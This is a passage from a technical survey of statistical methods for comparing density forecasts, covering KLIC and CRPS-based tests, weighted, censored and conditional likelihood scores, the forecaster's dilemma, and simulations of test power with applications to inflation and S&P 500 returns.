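| ARX only, SIC and AIC | ARX, 1 lag, normal | ARX, 1 lag, Student t | 0.079 | 0.040 to 0.061 | Below 0.1 |

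They conclude that AIC gives better point forecasts but not better density forecasts, so the choice of lags depends on whether the user wants the mean or the whole distribution. They also find that unemployment and fat tails both help among the models with lags chosen by AIC. But the one-lag autoregression with normal errors has the lowest loss of all, so a researcher who had looked only at the AIC models would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

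In the fourth comparison, they name the ARX model with normal errors and lags chosen by SIC as the preferred model, but in their table that model is the rejected benchmark, with a loss of 2.011. The same model with Student t errors has the lowest loss, 1.933.

A larger problem is that the density losses are too large to come from forecasts with the point errors in the same table. A density loss of 2.177 is an average of 0.126 per forecast and threshold. Because 12-month inflation ranged over about 14 percentage points in these 50 years, that average corresponds to a CRPS of about 1.8 points. The same model's point forecasts typically missed by 0.29 points, and a normal forecast with a matching standard deviation would have a CRPS of about 0.16. With such small misses, a normal forecast would need a standard deviation of between 7 and 8 points to have a CRPS of 1.8.

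The one-lag autoregression's error of 2.89 points is just as odd. The 12-month inflation rate usually moves by a few tenths of a point from month to month, and an autoregression with a coefficient near 1 forecasts almost no change. This model's point error is also about four to ten times that of the others, yet it has the best density loss. A mistake in the computations or in matching forecasts to outcomes seems more likely than a real conflict between point and density accuracy.

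The critical values in the second comparison are also suspect. Under the null hypothesis, each recentred Sₖ should be negative about half the time, so the largest of the three should be negative no more than half the time. But at least 80% of the bootstrap values were negative at every block length. Correcting the critical values would probably not overturn the rejection, since S is nearly 20 times the largest of them.

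The fourth result is more fragile. Corradi and Swanson's earlier draft has the same losses and statistics but uses other versions of the bootstrap. In one of them, with blocks of 20 months, the 10% critical value is 0.0793, just above the statistic of 0.0786. Corradi and Swanson present the application as an illustration, and it shows how to run the test but is poor evidence about how to forecast inflation.

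### Squared error or the KLIC?

The two measures can rank forecasts differently, as the three wrong forecasts of a true N(0, 1) from the first section show. The squared gap here gives every threshold a weight of 1.

| Forecast | KLIC | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.318 | 0.092 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.046 |

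The overconfident forecast is the worst of the three by the KLIC but the best by the squared gap. When the outcome is 3, its log score is 12.8 below that of the true density, while its CRPS is only 0.28 worse. The CRPS shortfall is at most 0.282 for any outcome, so one bad month can't decide a comparison by squared error, though it can decide one by the log score.

The same property makes squared error insensitive to rare events. Suppose a large loss has a true probability of 1% and a model gives it 0.1%. The squared error is 0.000081, the same as when a model gives 50.9% to an event with a true probability of 50%. But the KLIC, computed only on whether the event happens, is nearly 90 times as large in the first case. The KLIC is therefore closer to what a user needs when setting a bank's capital, unless the squared error is weighted heavily toward the tail.

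Squared error has a clear advantage over the log score for forecasts that give zero probability to some outcomes. Survey respondents often assign probabilities to a few ranges of inflation and leave the rest empty. If inflation lands in an empty range, the log score is minus infinity, and no later forecast can offset it. The squared-error loss stays between 0 and 1 when the weights integrate to 1. It also needs no density, so it works for forecasts that consist of simulated draws. In 2011 Corradi and Swanson extended the test to continuous-time models whose distributions can only be simulated.

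The weights are useful, but they also let a researcher choose which forecast wins. At a threshold of 0, for example, the forecast whose standard deviation is twice the true one has no error, while the forecast with its mean off by 0.5 has a squared gap of 0.037. At −2, the wide forecast has a squared gap of 0.018 and the shifted one 0.0003. The researcher should therefore choose the weights based on how the forecast will be used, before seeing the results.

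Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on how the variable is measured. Weights that are equal over stock prices are unequal over log prices, so the ranking of the forecasts can change. The KLIC is the same in both cases, because changing the variable multiplies the true density and the forecast density by the same factor.

The log score also needs much less computation, since the reality check requires no re-estimation when the parameters are estimated by maximum likelihood. In the inflation example, each squared-error comparison needs 120,000 re-estimations per block length (100 resamples, 300 forecast dates and four models). The KLIC also has a theoretical link to Bayesian model choice. Corradi and Swanson cite a result by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez that the best model by the KLIC has the highest posterior probability.

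Corradi and Swanson see neither measure as more natural and suggest that a researcher may want to run both tests. That is sensible advice when the tests agree, but when they disagree, as on the overconfident forecast, the researcher has to decide how much it matters to be surprised by an extreme outcome.

### Rankings that hold for every loss

In *Robust Forecast Comparison* (2017), Sainan Jin, Corradi and Swanson later compared the distributions of point forecast errors so that the ranking would not depend on the choice of loss. Forecast A is at least as good as forecast B for every loss that grows with the size of the error if A's error is at least as likely as B's to be below x for every positive x, and at most as likely for every negative x. The test measures the largest violation of these conditions. A second version covers only convex losses, which rise at an increasing or constant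 rate, and can therefore rank more pairs of forecasts.

Many pairs remain unranked. If A's errors are N(0, 1) and B's are N(0.5, 0.25), B is biased but is less likely to make very large errors. A user harmed only by errors above 2 prefers B, while a user harmed by any positive error prefers A.

The 2017 tests are conservative unless all the forecasts are equally good. Corradi, Jin and Swanson removed this weakness in *Robust forecast superiority testing with an application to assessing pools of expert forecasters* (2023). They applied the new tests to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. At a horizon of four quarters, combining the forecasts of the forecasters with the best past records did better than taking the mean or median of the whole panel.

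These tests concern point forecasts, but the same reasoning applies to densities. If one density forecast has a smaller expected squared gap than another at every threshold, it is more accurate under any weighting of the thresholds. The shifted forecast and the wide one don't meet this condition because each is better at some thresholds. To rank such a pair, the researcher has to decide which part of the distribution matters.

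## Comparing one region of the distribution, from US inflation to stock market losses

Corradi and Swanson's weights let a researcher emphasise one part of the distribution, but only with squared error. *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Amisano and Giacomini, 2007) instead multiplies the log score by a weight that depends on the outcome. This method is simple, but a forecaster can raise the weighted score by overstating the probability of the chosen region. Later researchers fixed this flaw, but they still disagree about how much a test gains by concentrating on one region.

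### The weighted likelihood ratio test

The test multiplies each period's score difference by a weight w(yₜ):

dₜ = w(yₜ) [ln f₁(yₜ) − ln f₂(yₜ)].

The rest is the same as in a Diebold-Mariano test. If every weight is 1, the test extends Vuong's test to time series and out-of-sample forecasts. Like Giacomini and White's test, the test compares forecasting methods with their estimation noise included, so the forecasts may come from nested or non-nested models and from classical or Bayesian estimation.

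The weights apply to outcomes standardised by their mean and standard deviation in the estimation sample. If φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function, the weight on a standardised outcome y is φ(y) for the centre, 1 − φ(y)/φ(0) for both tails, 1 − Φ(y) for the left tail and Φ(y) for the right tail. An outcome two standard deviations below the mean has a weight of 0.98 in a left-tail comparison and 0.02 in a right-tail one.

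Amisano and Giacomini applied the test to US inflation data from 1958 to 2004. They compared a linear Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, with a Markov-switching version whose parameters jump between regimes at random. They estimated each model by maximum likelihood and by Bayesian methods. The Markov-switching model estimated by maximum likelihood gave the best density forecasts.

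A Markov-switching density is a mixture, which usually has fatter tails than a normal distribution. Suppose the error's standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points in a calm regime and 0.6 in a turbulent one, and the turbulent regime has a 20% chance of applying next month. The probability of an error of more than one percentage point is then 1.9%, compared with 0.2% under a normal distribution with the same variance. The weighted score tends to favour fat tails whether or not they are correct, so a win for the Markov-switching model in a tail-weighted comparison would be weaker evidence than a win on the plain log score.

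### Why the weighted score favours exaggeration

Suppose the tail has a true probability of 0.1. One forecast is the true density. The other doubles the density throughout the tail, which raises the tail's probability to 0.2, and multiplies it by 8/9 elsewhere. If the log score has a weight of 1 in the tail and 0 outside it, the second forecast scores ln 2 higher than the true density when the outcome falls in the tail and the same otherwise. Its score is therefore higher by 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069 per period on average. A forecast that put all its probability in the tail, by multiplying the true density there by 10, would score higher than the true density by 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.230 on average.

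The plain log score does not have this problem, because a density must integrate to 1. Extra probability in one place means less somewhere else, and the forecaster gets a worse score when outcomes land there. Giving those outcomes zero weight removes that penalty.

Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan showed that, for any weight w, the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to w(y) f₀(y), the weight times the true density. The table applies this result to Amisano and Giacomini's four weights when the true density is N(0, 1).

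| Region | Weight | Forecast with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | φ(y) | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.71 |
| Both tails | 1 − φ(y)/φ(0) | Two peaks, none of the density at 0, standard deviation 1.49 |
| Left tail | 1 − Φ(y) | Mean −0.56, standard deviation 0.83 |
| Right tail | Φ(y) | Mean 0.56, standard deviation 0.83 |

So a forecaster who knows the true density gets the best score by reporting a density that is too narrow if the score weights the centre, or one shifted down by more than half a standard deviation if it weights the left tail.

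A related score, built on Berkowitz's transformed PITs, has a similar fault. Berkowitz's censored test is a valid check of one forecast's tail, but Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu used its likelihood in 2004 to compare forecasts. For an outcome in the tail, the score is ln φ(z*), where z* is the transformed PIT. But the forecast density is f(y) = φ(z*) |dz*/dy|, and the score leaves out the second factor, which is larger for more concentrated forecasts. If the score were applied to the whole distribution, a forecast with ten times the true standard deviation would beat the true density by 0.495 per period, because the forecast's z* are all close to zero.

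*Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) still describes a weighted log score for evaluating tail risks, defined as the integral of w(y) ln f(y) over all y, with weights that integrate to 1. As written, the formula doesn't contain the outcome, and the density f that maximises it is w, whatever the data.

### Conditional and censored likelihood

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two corrections in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (2008), published in 2011 as *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*. They treat each observation as a two-stage experiment. The first stage reveals only whether the outcome is at or below a threshold r, and the second reveals its value. The log likelihood of any part of this experiment is a proper score, for the same reason that the plain log score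 is proper.

The conditional likelihood score uses only the second stage, and only for outcomes in the tail:

CL = 1{y ≤ r} ln[f(y)/F(r)].

Dividing by F(r) rescales the tail so that it integrates to 1. Exaggerating the tail's probability then doesn't improve the score, but the score no longer depends on the forecast's tail probability at all. In the example above, the true density and its rival have the same tail shape, so they receive the same score.

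The censored likelihood score uses the first stage as well:

CSL = 1{y ≤ r} ln f(y) + 1{y > r} ln[1 − F(r)].

When the outcome falls outside the tail, the forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that event. The rival still gains 0.069 per period from tail outcomes, but it loses 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.106 from the others, so the true density scores higher by 0.037 per period.

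Adding and subtracting 1{y ≤ r} ln F(r) shows that the censored score equals the conditional score plus the log score for a yes-or-no forecast of whether a tail event occurs. A forecast's expected censored score is therefore lower than the true density's by the sum of a KLIC for the tail's probability and a KLIC for its shape, with the second weighted by the true probability of a tail event. The plain log score adds a third term for the shape of the density outside the tail.

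The next table gives the true density's expected lead per period under each score. The middle column covers the example with the doubled tail. In the last column, the true density is N(0, 1), the rival is a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and variance 1, and the threshold is −2.5. The Student t gives outcomes below −2.5 a probability of 1.16%, compared with a true probability of 0.62%.

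| Score | Rival doubles the tail density | Rival is a Student t |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted log score | −0.069 | −0.0022 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0 | 0.0017 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.037 | 0.0032 |
| Plain log score | 0.037 | 0.025 |

A sharp threshold is not always appropriate. A central bank may care about high inflation without having an exact point in mind at which it becomes high. Diks and colleagues extend both scores to any weight between 0 and 1:

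CL = w(y) ln[f(y)/W], and CSL = w(y) ln f(y) + [1 − w(y)] ln(1 − W),

where W is the average weight under the forecast density, ∫ w(x) f(x) dx. One of their weights is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(a(y − r))), which falls from 1 to 0 around r, more steeply for larger a. With a = 1 the two scores gave very similar results in their simulations, and by a = 10 the results were close to those for a sharp threshold.

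### A normal distribution against a Student t

Diks and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 2,000 outcomes from N(0, 1) and compared the correct forecast with a Student t forecast, using a threshold of −2.5. The weighted log score favoured the Student t in almost every sample. Both repaired scores favoured the normal, the censored score by a larger margin.

They then measured how often a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects in favour of each forecast, for samples of 500 and 2,000 and for thresholds from −4 to 4. When the threshold is so high that the tail includes nearly the whole distribution, the weighted, conditional and censored scores are equivalent to the plain log score, and tests based on them have a power of about 80% with 500 forecasts and nearly 100% with 2,000.

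The test on the weighted log score works at some lower thresholds and picks the wrong forecast at others, because the two densities cross. The normal density is higher than the Student t when the outcome is between about 0.7 and 2.55 from zero, and lower both nearer the centre and further out. A weighted score with threshold r adds up the differences to the left of r, so the sign of the total depends on which of these ranges it includes. If the truth is N(0, 1), the normal scores higher by about 0.048 per forecast at a threshold of −0.7, but the Student t scores higher by about 0.023 at a threshold of 0.7. A larger sample makes the wrong choice more likely, because it gives a more precise estimate of a misleading average.

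The repaired scores almost never gave significant results in favor of the wrong forecast. The exception was the censored score when the true distribution was Student t, the threshold was far out in the tail and there were only 500 forecasts. With 2,000 forecasts, these false rejections became much rarer. The censored score kept more power than the conditional score as the threshold moved into the tail, especially when the true distribution was normal.

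To check the size of the tests, Diks and colleagues needed two equally accurate forecasts. They could not construct a pair that stays equally accurate at every threshold in the tail, so they used a central range from −r to r instead. The true density was N(0, 1) and the forecasts were N(−0.2, 1) and N(0.2, 1), which are equally accurate for any r by symmetry. Rejection rates were close to their nominal levels, even with 100 forecasts.

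### Two forecasts of stock market losses

Their application uses 7,115 daily S&P 500 returns from January 1980 to March 2008. They estimated two GARCH models on a rolling window of 2,000 days, which left 5,115 one-day-ahead forecasts starting in December 1987. The models differ only in the distribution of the shocks, which is a Student t with estimated degrees of freedom in one and a Laplace in the other. For each day they set the threshold at the 5% or 1% quantile of the returns in the estimation window. The table shows the Student t model's average lead in log points per day, with the test statistic in brackets.

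| Score | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted log score | −0.0053 (−4.82) | −0.0032 (−3.84) |
| Censored normal score (from transformed PITs) | −0.0081 (−5.27) | −0.0068 (−4.38) |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.0016 (2.33) | 0.0008 (1.82) |
| Censored likelihood | 0.0016 (1.54) | 0.0012 (1.37) |

The two flawed scores strongly favour the Laplace distribution, and the two repaired scores favour the Student t. The Laplace has the fatter tails here because the estimated degrees of freedom were usually slightly above six, where the Student t's excess kurtosis falls below the Laplace's 3. The weighted and conditional scores differ only in the logarithm of the tail's probability, so subtracting one from the other gives the part of the Laplace's lead that comes from that term, which is 0.0069 per day at the 5% threshold. If returns fell below that threshold on about 5% of days,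 the Laplace gave the tail a probability roughly 15% higher than the Student t did on those days. At the 1% threshold, the same calculation gives roughly 50%.

Value-at-Risk (VaR) shows whether the extra probability was justified. A forecast's 1% VaR is the level that losses should exceed on 1% of days if the forecast is correct, or about 51 days in this sample.

| | Student t | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
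| Average 5% VaR (loss) | 1.49% | 1.62% |
| Days with a larger loss | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Average 1% VaR (loss) | 2.47% | 2.79% |
| Days with a larger loss | 1.04% | 0.55% |

Losses exceeded the Laplace model's 1% VaR on only about 28 days. A test of whether losses exceed the VaR at the correct frequency rejects the Laplace model for both the 1% VaR (p = 0.0004) and the 5% VaR (p = 0.0016), but does not reject the Student t for either. The Laplace model also overstated the average size of the losses beyond its 1% VaR, though this result is only marginally significant (p = 0.0485). A bank that chose its model by the weighted log score would have set aside too much capital.

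The VaR results support the Student t more strongly than the censored score does. The censored score's statistics, 1.54 and 1.37, are not significant at the 5% level even in a one-sided test. At the 5% threshold, the Student t has the same average lead, 0.0016, under the conditional and censored scores. The forecast frequency of tail events therefore added almost nothing to the lead but added noise, which would explain the censored score's lower statistic.

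### Weights on thresholds and censoring of other scores

The threshold-weighted CRPS, the loss in Corradi and Swanson's tests, avoids the flaw because it weights thresholds rather than outcomes. At a threshold u, the forecast is a single probability F(u), and the squared error of that probability is a proper score. A sum of proper scores with fixed, nonnegative weights is also proper. In the example with the doubled tail, the rival's expected loss exceeds the truth's by (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 at the edge of the tail and by the square of the true probability at lower thresholds, so the rival cannot have a lower expected loss under any such weights. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed this score for comparing forecasts by region and applied it to the Bank of England's fan charts.

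Squared error barely registers the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of a large loss, as the previous section's example showed. *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes a version that replaces the squared error at each threshold with a logarithm:

−∫ w(u) ln|F(u) − 1{y > u}| du.

Lower scores are better. This score is proper for the same reason, and it penalises a forecast much more heavily for nearly ruling out an event that then happens.

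Weights on thresholds select which outcomes matter, but they treat errors in both directions alike. A government that must launch a stimulus if employment falls too far is harmed more by an overly optimistic forecast than by an overly pessimistic one. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* builds a score for such users from a squared-error score for yes-or-no events, with a parameter c between 0 and 1. At c = 0.5, the score penalizes errors in both directions equally. As c approaches 1, forecasts that put too much probability on low values receive a larger penalty, and as c approaches 0, forecasts that put too much on high values do. The score is strictly proper for every c, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating.

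Censoring also works for scores other than the logarithm. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) deals with medical and similar data in which some observations end early, so the researcher knows only that a patient survived past a certain date. It censors the forecast in the same way as the observation, then applies an ordinary proper score. Censoring merges all outcomes outside the region into a single point and gives it the forecast's total probability for those outcomes. The result measures the distance between the censored forecast and the censored truth, so two forecasts that agree inside the region get the same score, even if their shapes differ outside it.

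The CRPS uses distances between values, so we must also choose a position on the number line for the single point. Placing the point at the threshold gives the threshold-weighted CRPS with a weight of 1 inside the tail and 0 outside.

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) instead starts by rescaling the forecast to integrate to 1 within the region. Applying any strictly proper score to the rescaled forecast and multiplying by the weight gives a score that identifies the true density there up to a constant factor. With the log score, this gives the conditional likelihood. That factor is the frequency of tail events, which matters to most users. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses the censored score for both tails and cites a proof from the same year that censoring is the natural way to restrict a strictly proper score to a region. It takes its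 thresholds from a rolling window of past outcomes, so the tails move with the level of the series, and chooses them to leave enough outcomes in each tail.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People more often focus on extremes without a formula, by looking back at disasters and asking who predicted them. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists, and Italy's supreme court upheld the acquittal in 2015. After the financial crisis, newspapers praised the economists who had forecast it.

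*Forecaster's Dilemma* shows by simulation why this practice misleads. The outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. One forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 2/3), and another does not and issues N(0, 1), like the analyst and her colleague in the earlier example. A third, the extremist, knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it. Lower values in the table are better. The last column is the censored score for outcomes above 1.64, with its sign reversed.

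| Forecast | Log loss, all outcomes | Log loss, only outcomes above 1.64 | Censored loss, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(μ, 2/3) | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| N(0, 1) | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| N(μ + 2.5, 2/3), the extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist scores better than the well-informed forecaster when only the top 5% of outcomes count. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, because most of the outcome comes from the unpredictable part. The well-informed forecaster is therefore 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist, at 3.17, is 1.17 too high. By the log score, the extremist does better on the top 5% of outcomes only if the unpredictable part accounts for more than about 61% of the variance. In daily stock returns, the unpredictable share is far above that level.

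Dropping the ordinary periods is the same as giving them a weight of zero, so it produces exactly the same ranking as the weighted log score and gives forecasters the same incentive to exaggerate. Selecting periods by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, outcomes on the days with warnings should match those probabilities on average, which anyone can check.

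In a real example, the same study forecasts US inflation and GDP growth each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. It compares an AR model with a vector autoregression (VAR), which also uses unemployment and interest rates. Each model has one version with fixed parameters and one with coefficients and volatility that drift over time. The table shows the CRPS of the one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts over all quarters, over only the quarters with inflation above 0.98% (about a tenth of them), and with threshold weights on values above 0.98%. A lower CRPS is better.

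| Model | All quarters | High-inflation quarters only | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR, fixed | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| AR, drifting | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| VAR, fixed | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| VAR, drifting | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The drifting AR model ranks best of the four by the two proper scores but second worst when only the high-inflation quarters are scored. The study's text names the fixed AR model as the winner on extreme quarters for both variables, but in its own figures for inflation, the fixed VAR is ahead in three of the four comparisons. On high-inflation quarters alone, all four models also appear to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible.

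The comparison uses the CRPS rather than the censored likelihood for the tails because these Bayesian forecasts consist of simulated draws. Researchers often approximate the log score of such forecasts by fitting a normal density to the draws, but this approximation makes the conditional and censored scores improper.

### Does concentrating on the tail give a more powerful test?

*Forecaster's Dilemma* finds that a test of the tail alone is generally no better at detecting a wrong tail than a test of the whole distribution. It repeats the comparison of a true N(0, 1) with the Student t, choosing the sample size so that five outcomes on average fall below the threshold. At a threshold of −2.5, that takes about 800 forecasts. For thresholds far out in the tail, the plain log score has much higher power than the conditional score, the censored score or the threshold-weighted CRPS.

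The Neyman-Pearson lemma explains this. When one fully specified distribution is tested against another, the most powerful test of a given size rejects when the likelihood ratio is large enough. The logarithm of that ratio is the sum of the log score differences, which the Diebold-Mariano test also uses, although it has to estimate its critical value. Restricting the score to the tail discards evidence from the rest of the distribution. In this example, the plain log score has an expected lead of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.21 per forecast, while the censored score at −2.5 has a lead of 0.0032 and a standard deviation of 0.047. By the normal approximation, which is rough for so few tail events, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 540 forecasts for 80% power with the plain score and about 1,700 with the censored one.

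The lemma assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right. *Forecaster's Dilemma* therefore adds a second experiment in which both are wrong and differ only for positive outcomes. The 100 outcomes are drawn from a standard normal distribution. One forecast has the same left half as the normal but a fat right tail, and the other is an equal mixture of the normal and this fat-tailed distribution. The mixture is closer to the truth, and the censored score and the threshold-weighted CRPS detect this more often as the threshold rises. The conditional score loses power, because soon no outcome exceeds the threshold and every conditional score is zero.

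When the outcomes come from the fat-tailed distribution, the mixture should beat the normal. But as the threshold rises, tests on the censored score and the weighted CRPS increasingly reject in favour of the normal. Suppose the true chance of exceeding the threshold is 0.5%. In 61% of samples of 100, no outcome exceeds it. The censored score is then ln[1 − F̄] in every period, where F̄ is the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold, and the forecast with the thinner tail scores higher. If the forecasts don't change from period to period, neither does the score difference, so its estimated variance is zero and even a tiny difference looks overwhelmingly significant. This also casts doubt on the gains in the first half of the experiment, where the forecast with the thinner tail was the better one.

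Power aside, a tail score can identify the more useful forecast when both candidates are wrong in different places. Suppose the tail has a true probability of 5%. One forecast is exactly right in the tail but has the wrong shape elsewhere, which lowers its expected log score by 0.05 per period. Another has the right shape on both sides of the threshold but gives the tail a probability of 10%, which lowers its score by 0.017. The plain log score therefore favours the second forecast, and with enough data is certain to rank it higher. A bank that cares only about large losses should use the first, and the censored score favours it by 0.017. The Neyman-Pearson argument shows that the plain log score is better for finding out which of two distributions generated the data, but it does not apply when neither did.

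The small number of observations in the tail limits every method. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) scores models on only the largest observations, rescaled to remove the effect of the threshold, and proves that the average score converges to its true value and is approximately normal in large samples. The rescaling suits Pareto tails, in which the chance of a loss more than x times the threshold is x^(−1/γ) for a tail index γ. One tail loss in 16 is more than twice the threshold if the index is 1/4, and one in eight if it is 1/3. When the true index is 1/4, a forecast with that index beats one with an index of 1/3 by an average log score of 0.038 per tail observation, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 345 independent tail losses, or some 27 years of daily returns if the tail is the worst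 5% of days.

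## Simulations with a known true density: when the tests have power

When a test on real data fails to reject, the researcher can't tell whether the forecasts are equally good or the sample is too short. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true density, so they know which forecast is better and can count how often a test finds it. Mitchell and Hall ran such an experiment alongside their study of the UK fan charts. A short formula predicts most of its results and shows how many forecasts a comparison needs.

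### Two forecasters who each miss something

The outcome in every period is

y = ax₁ + bx₂ + e,

where x₁, x₂ and e are independent draws from N(0, 1). Forecaster 1 sees only x₁ and issues N(ax₁, 1). Forecaster 2 sees only x₂ and issues N(bx₂, 1). Each states a standard deviation of 1, which is too small unless the variable they miss has no effect. Both know their own coefficient, so there is no estimation error. Mitchell and Hall simulated 500 samples of 50 forecasts, a typical length in macroeconomics.

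Forecaster 1's error is e + bx₂ and forecaster 2's is e + ax₁. For a normal density with variance 1, the log score is a constant minus half the squared error. Forecast 2's lead in one period (−d in the earlier notation) is therefore

½(e + bx₂)² − ½(e + ax₁)² = e(bx₂ − ax₁) + ½(b²x₂² − a²x₁²).

The term with e averages zero and the squares average 1, so the mean lead is (b² − a²)/2. The term with e has variance a² + b². The square of a standard normal variable has variance 2, so the other two terms add b⁴/2 and a⁴/2. All three are uncorrelated, which gives

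variance = a² + b² + (a⁴ + b⁴)/2.

The Diebold-Mariano statistic is then roughly normal, with variance 1 and a mean of √50 times the ratio of the lead's mean to its standard deviation. The predicted rejection rate is the probability that the statistic falls outside ±1.96. The last column gives the number of forecasts needed for 80% power under the same approximation, which is 7.85 times the lead's variance divided by its squared mean.

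| a | b | Mean lead of forecast 2 | Standard deviation | Predicted rejection rate | Simulated rejection rate | Forecasts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.114 | 801 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.240 | 212 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.620 | 80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.910 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.862 | 53 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 2.32 | 0.31 | 0.304 | 184 |
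| 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 3.67 | 0.82 | 0.908 | 48 |

The prediction is close except where power is high. With 500 samples, chance can explain a difference of one or two points but not the gap between 0.82 and 0.91. The gap arises because the lead is skewed. Most of the lead comes from the few periods in which x₂ is large. A sample with few such periods has both a small average lead and a small estimated standard error, so the statistic falls by less than the average does. A second-order approximation that allows for this gives 0.91.

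Power depends on how good the two forecasts are, as well as on the gap between them. With a = 1 and b = 1.4, forecast 2 leads by 0.48, almost the same as with a = 0 and b = 1, but the test detects the lead in only 30% of samples, compared with 91% in the earlier case. Both forecasters now miss something important, so both make large errors, and the difference between their scores varies nearly twice as much. Mitchell and Hall also find in their simulations that, for a given ratio of the two KLICs, power is higher when the individual forecasts are better.

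When the two forecasts were equally good (a = b, with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1), the test rejected in 5.2%, 6.8%, 6.8% and 6.0% of samples. The average of 6.2% is slightly above the nominal 5%, but Mitchell and Hall report that the excess disappears in longer samples.

### Fifty-three years of quarterly data

The row with a = 0 and b = 0.4 is typical of the differences that matter in macroeconomics. Forecaster 2 has information that explains 14% of the variance of the outcome, and her forecast is the true density. Her errors are 7% smaller than her rival's. A test at the 5% level needs 212 independent forecasts to detect this difference with 80% power, which is 53 years of quarterly data, or 200 years if b = 0.2.

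When a = 0, the required number of forecasts is 7.85 × (2 + 4/b²), so halving a small b roughly quadruples it. This happens because the expected lead shrinks with the square of b, while the lead's standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to b. Autocorrelation raises the required number further, because it increases the variance of the average lead, and the required number grows by the same factor.

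Comparing two forecasts is still more powerful than testing one alone. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, Berkowitz's test rejected forecaster 1's density in 38% of samples, while the comparison found forecaster 2 better in 62%. The comparison has more power because it uses x₂, which enters forecaster 2's density but not forecaster 1's PITs.

The experiment also confirms that PIT-based KLICs can understate the true KLIC, as the UK data suggested. With a = 0 and b = 1, the true KLIC of forecast 1 is 0.5, but the PIT-based estimate averaged 0.187. Understating the spread accounts for 0.153 of the true KLIC and not knowing x₂ for the other 0.347, but the PITs reflect only the first part. Fitting three parameters to 50 observations adds about 0.03 to the estimate, which is why even a perfect forecast had an average estimate of about 0.03.

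Forecaster 1 could at least give his density the right width. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove that if two forecasters both issue the correct density given what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better informed one has the better expected score under any strictly proper rule, unless the extra knowledge doesn't change the forecast. With a = 0, forecaster 1 knows nothing useful, and his correct density is N(0, 1 + b²). For b = 1, issuing this density instead of his overconfident one reduces his average shortfall from 0.5 to 0.35. The smaller shortfall is easier to detect, because the overconfident forecast's scores are much noisier, and the test needs 33 forecasts instead of 48.

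Their result assumes that misspecification and estimation errors have a negligible effect on the scores, which they call a rather strong assumption. A forecaster with more information can score worse than one with less if she uses it badly.

They also show that a score for one feature of the distribution can have no power. Suppose each outcome comes, with equal probability, from N(0, 1) or from a normal distribution with mean −2.33 and standard deviation 2. Both distributions have their 99th percentile at 2.33. A forecaster who knows in advance which one applies will issue the same 99th percentile as one who doesn't, so a score for that percentile cannot separate them, however large the sample, but the log score of the whole density can.

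### Squared error against the log score

Corradi and Swanson's own simulations didn't measure the power of their comparison test, but the two-forecaster experiment allows a direct calculation. With equal weights on all thresholds, their loss is the CRPS, and with two forecasts and no estimated parameters their test is a Diebold-Mariano type test on the difference in CRPS. Forecast 2's mean lead becomes

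√(2/π) × [√(2 + b²) − √(2 + a²)],

and its variance has an exact formula too. The last row of the table adds a different kind of error, a forecast with the right centre whose standard deviation is 20% too large, compared with the true density.

| Comparison | Forecasts for 80% power, log score | Forecasts for 80% power, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0.4 | 212 | 215 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 48 | 42 |
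| a = 1, b = 1.4 | 184 | 186 |
| True density against one 20% too wide | 420 | about 510 |

When the forecasts differ in their centres, the choice between the CRPS and the log score hardly affects power. For very small differences, a test based on the CRPS needs about 5% more data than one based on the log score. For larger differences it can need less, because the CRPS rises only in proportion to a large error, while the log score of a normal density falls with the square of the error and is therefore noisier.

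The log score has a clearer advantage when the forecasts differ in spread. For very small errors in the standard deviation, the CRPS needs about 24% more forecasts than the log score to reach the same power.

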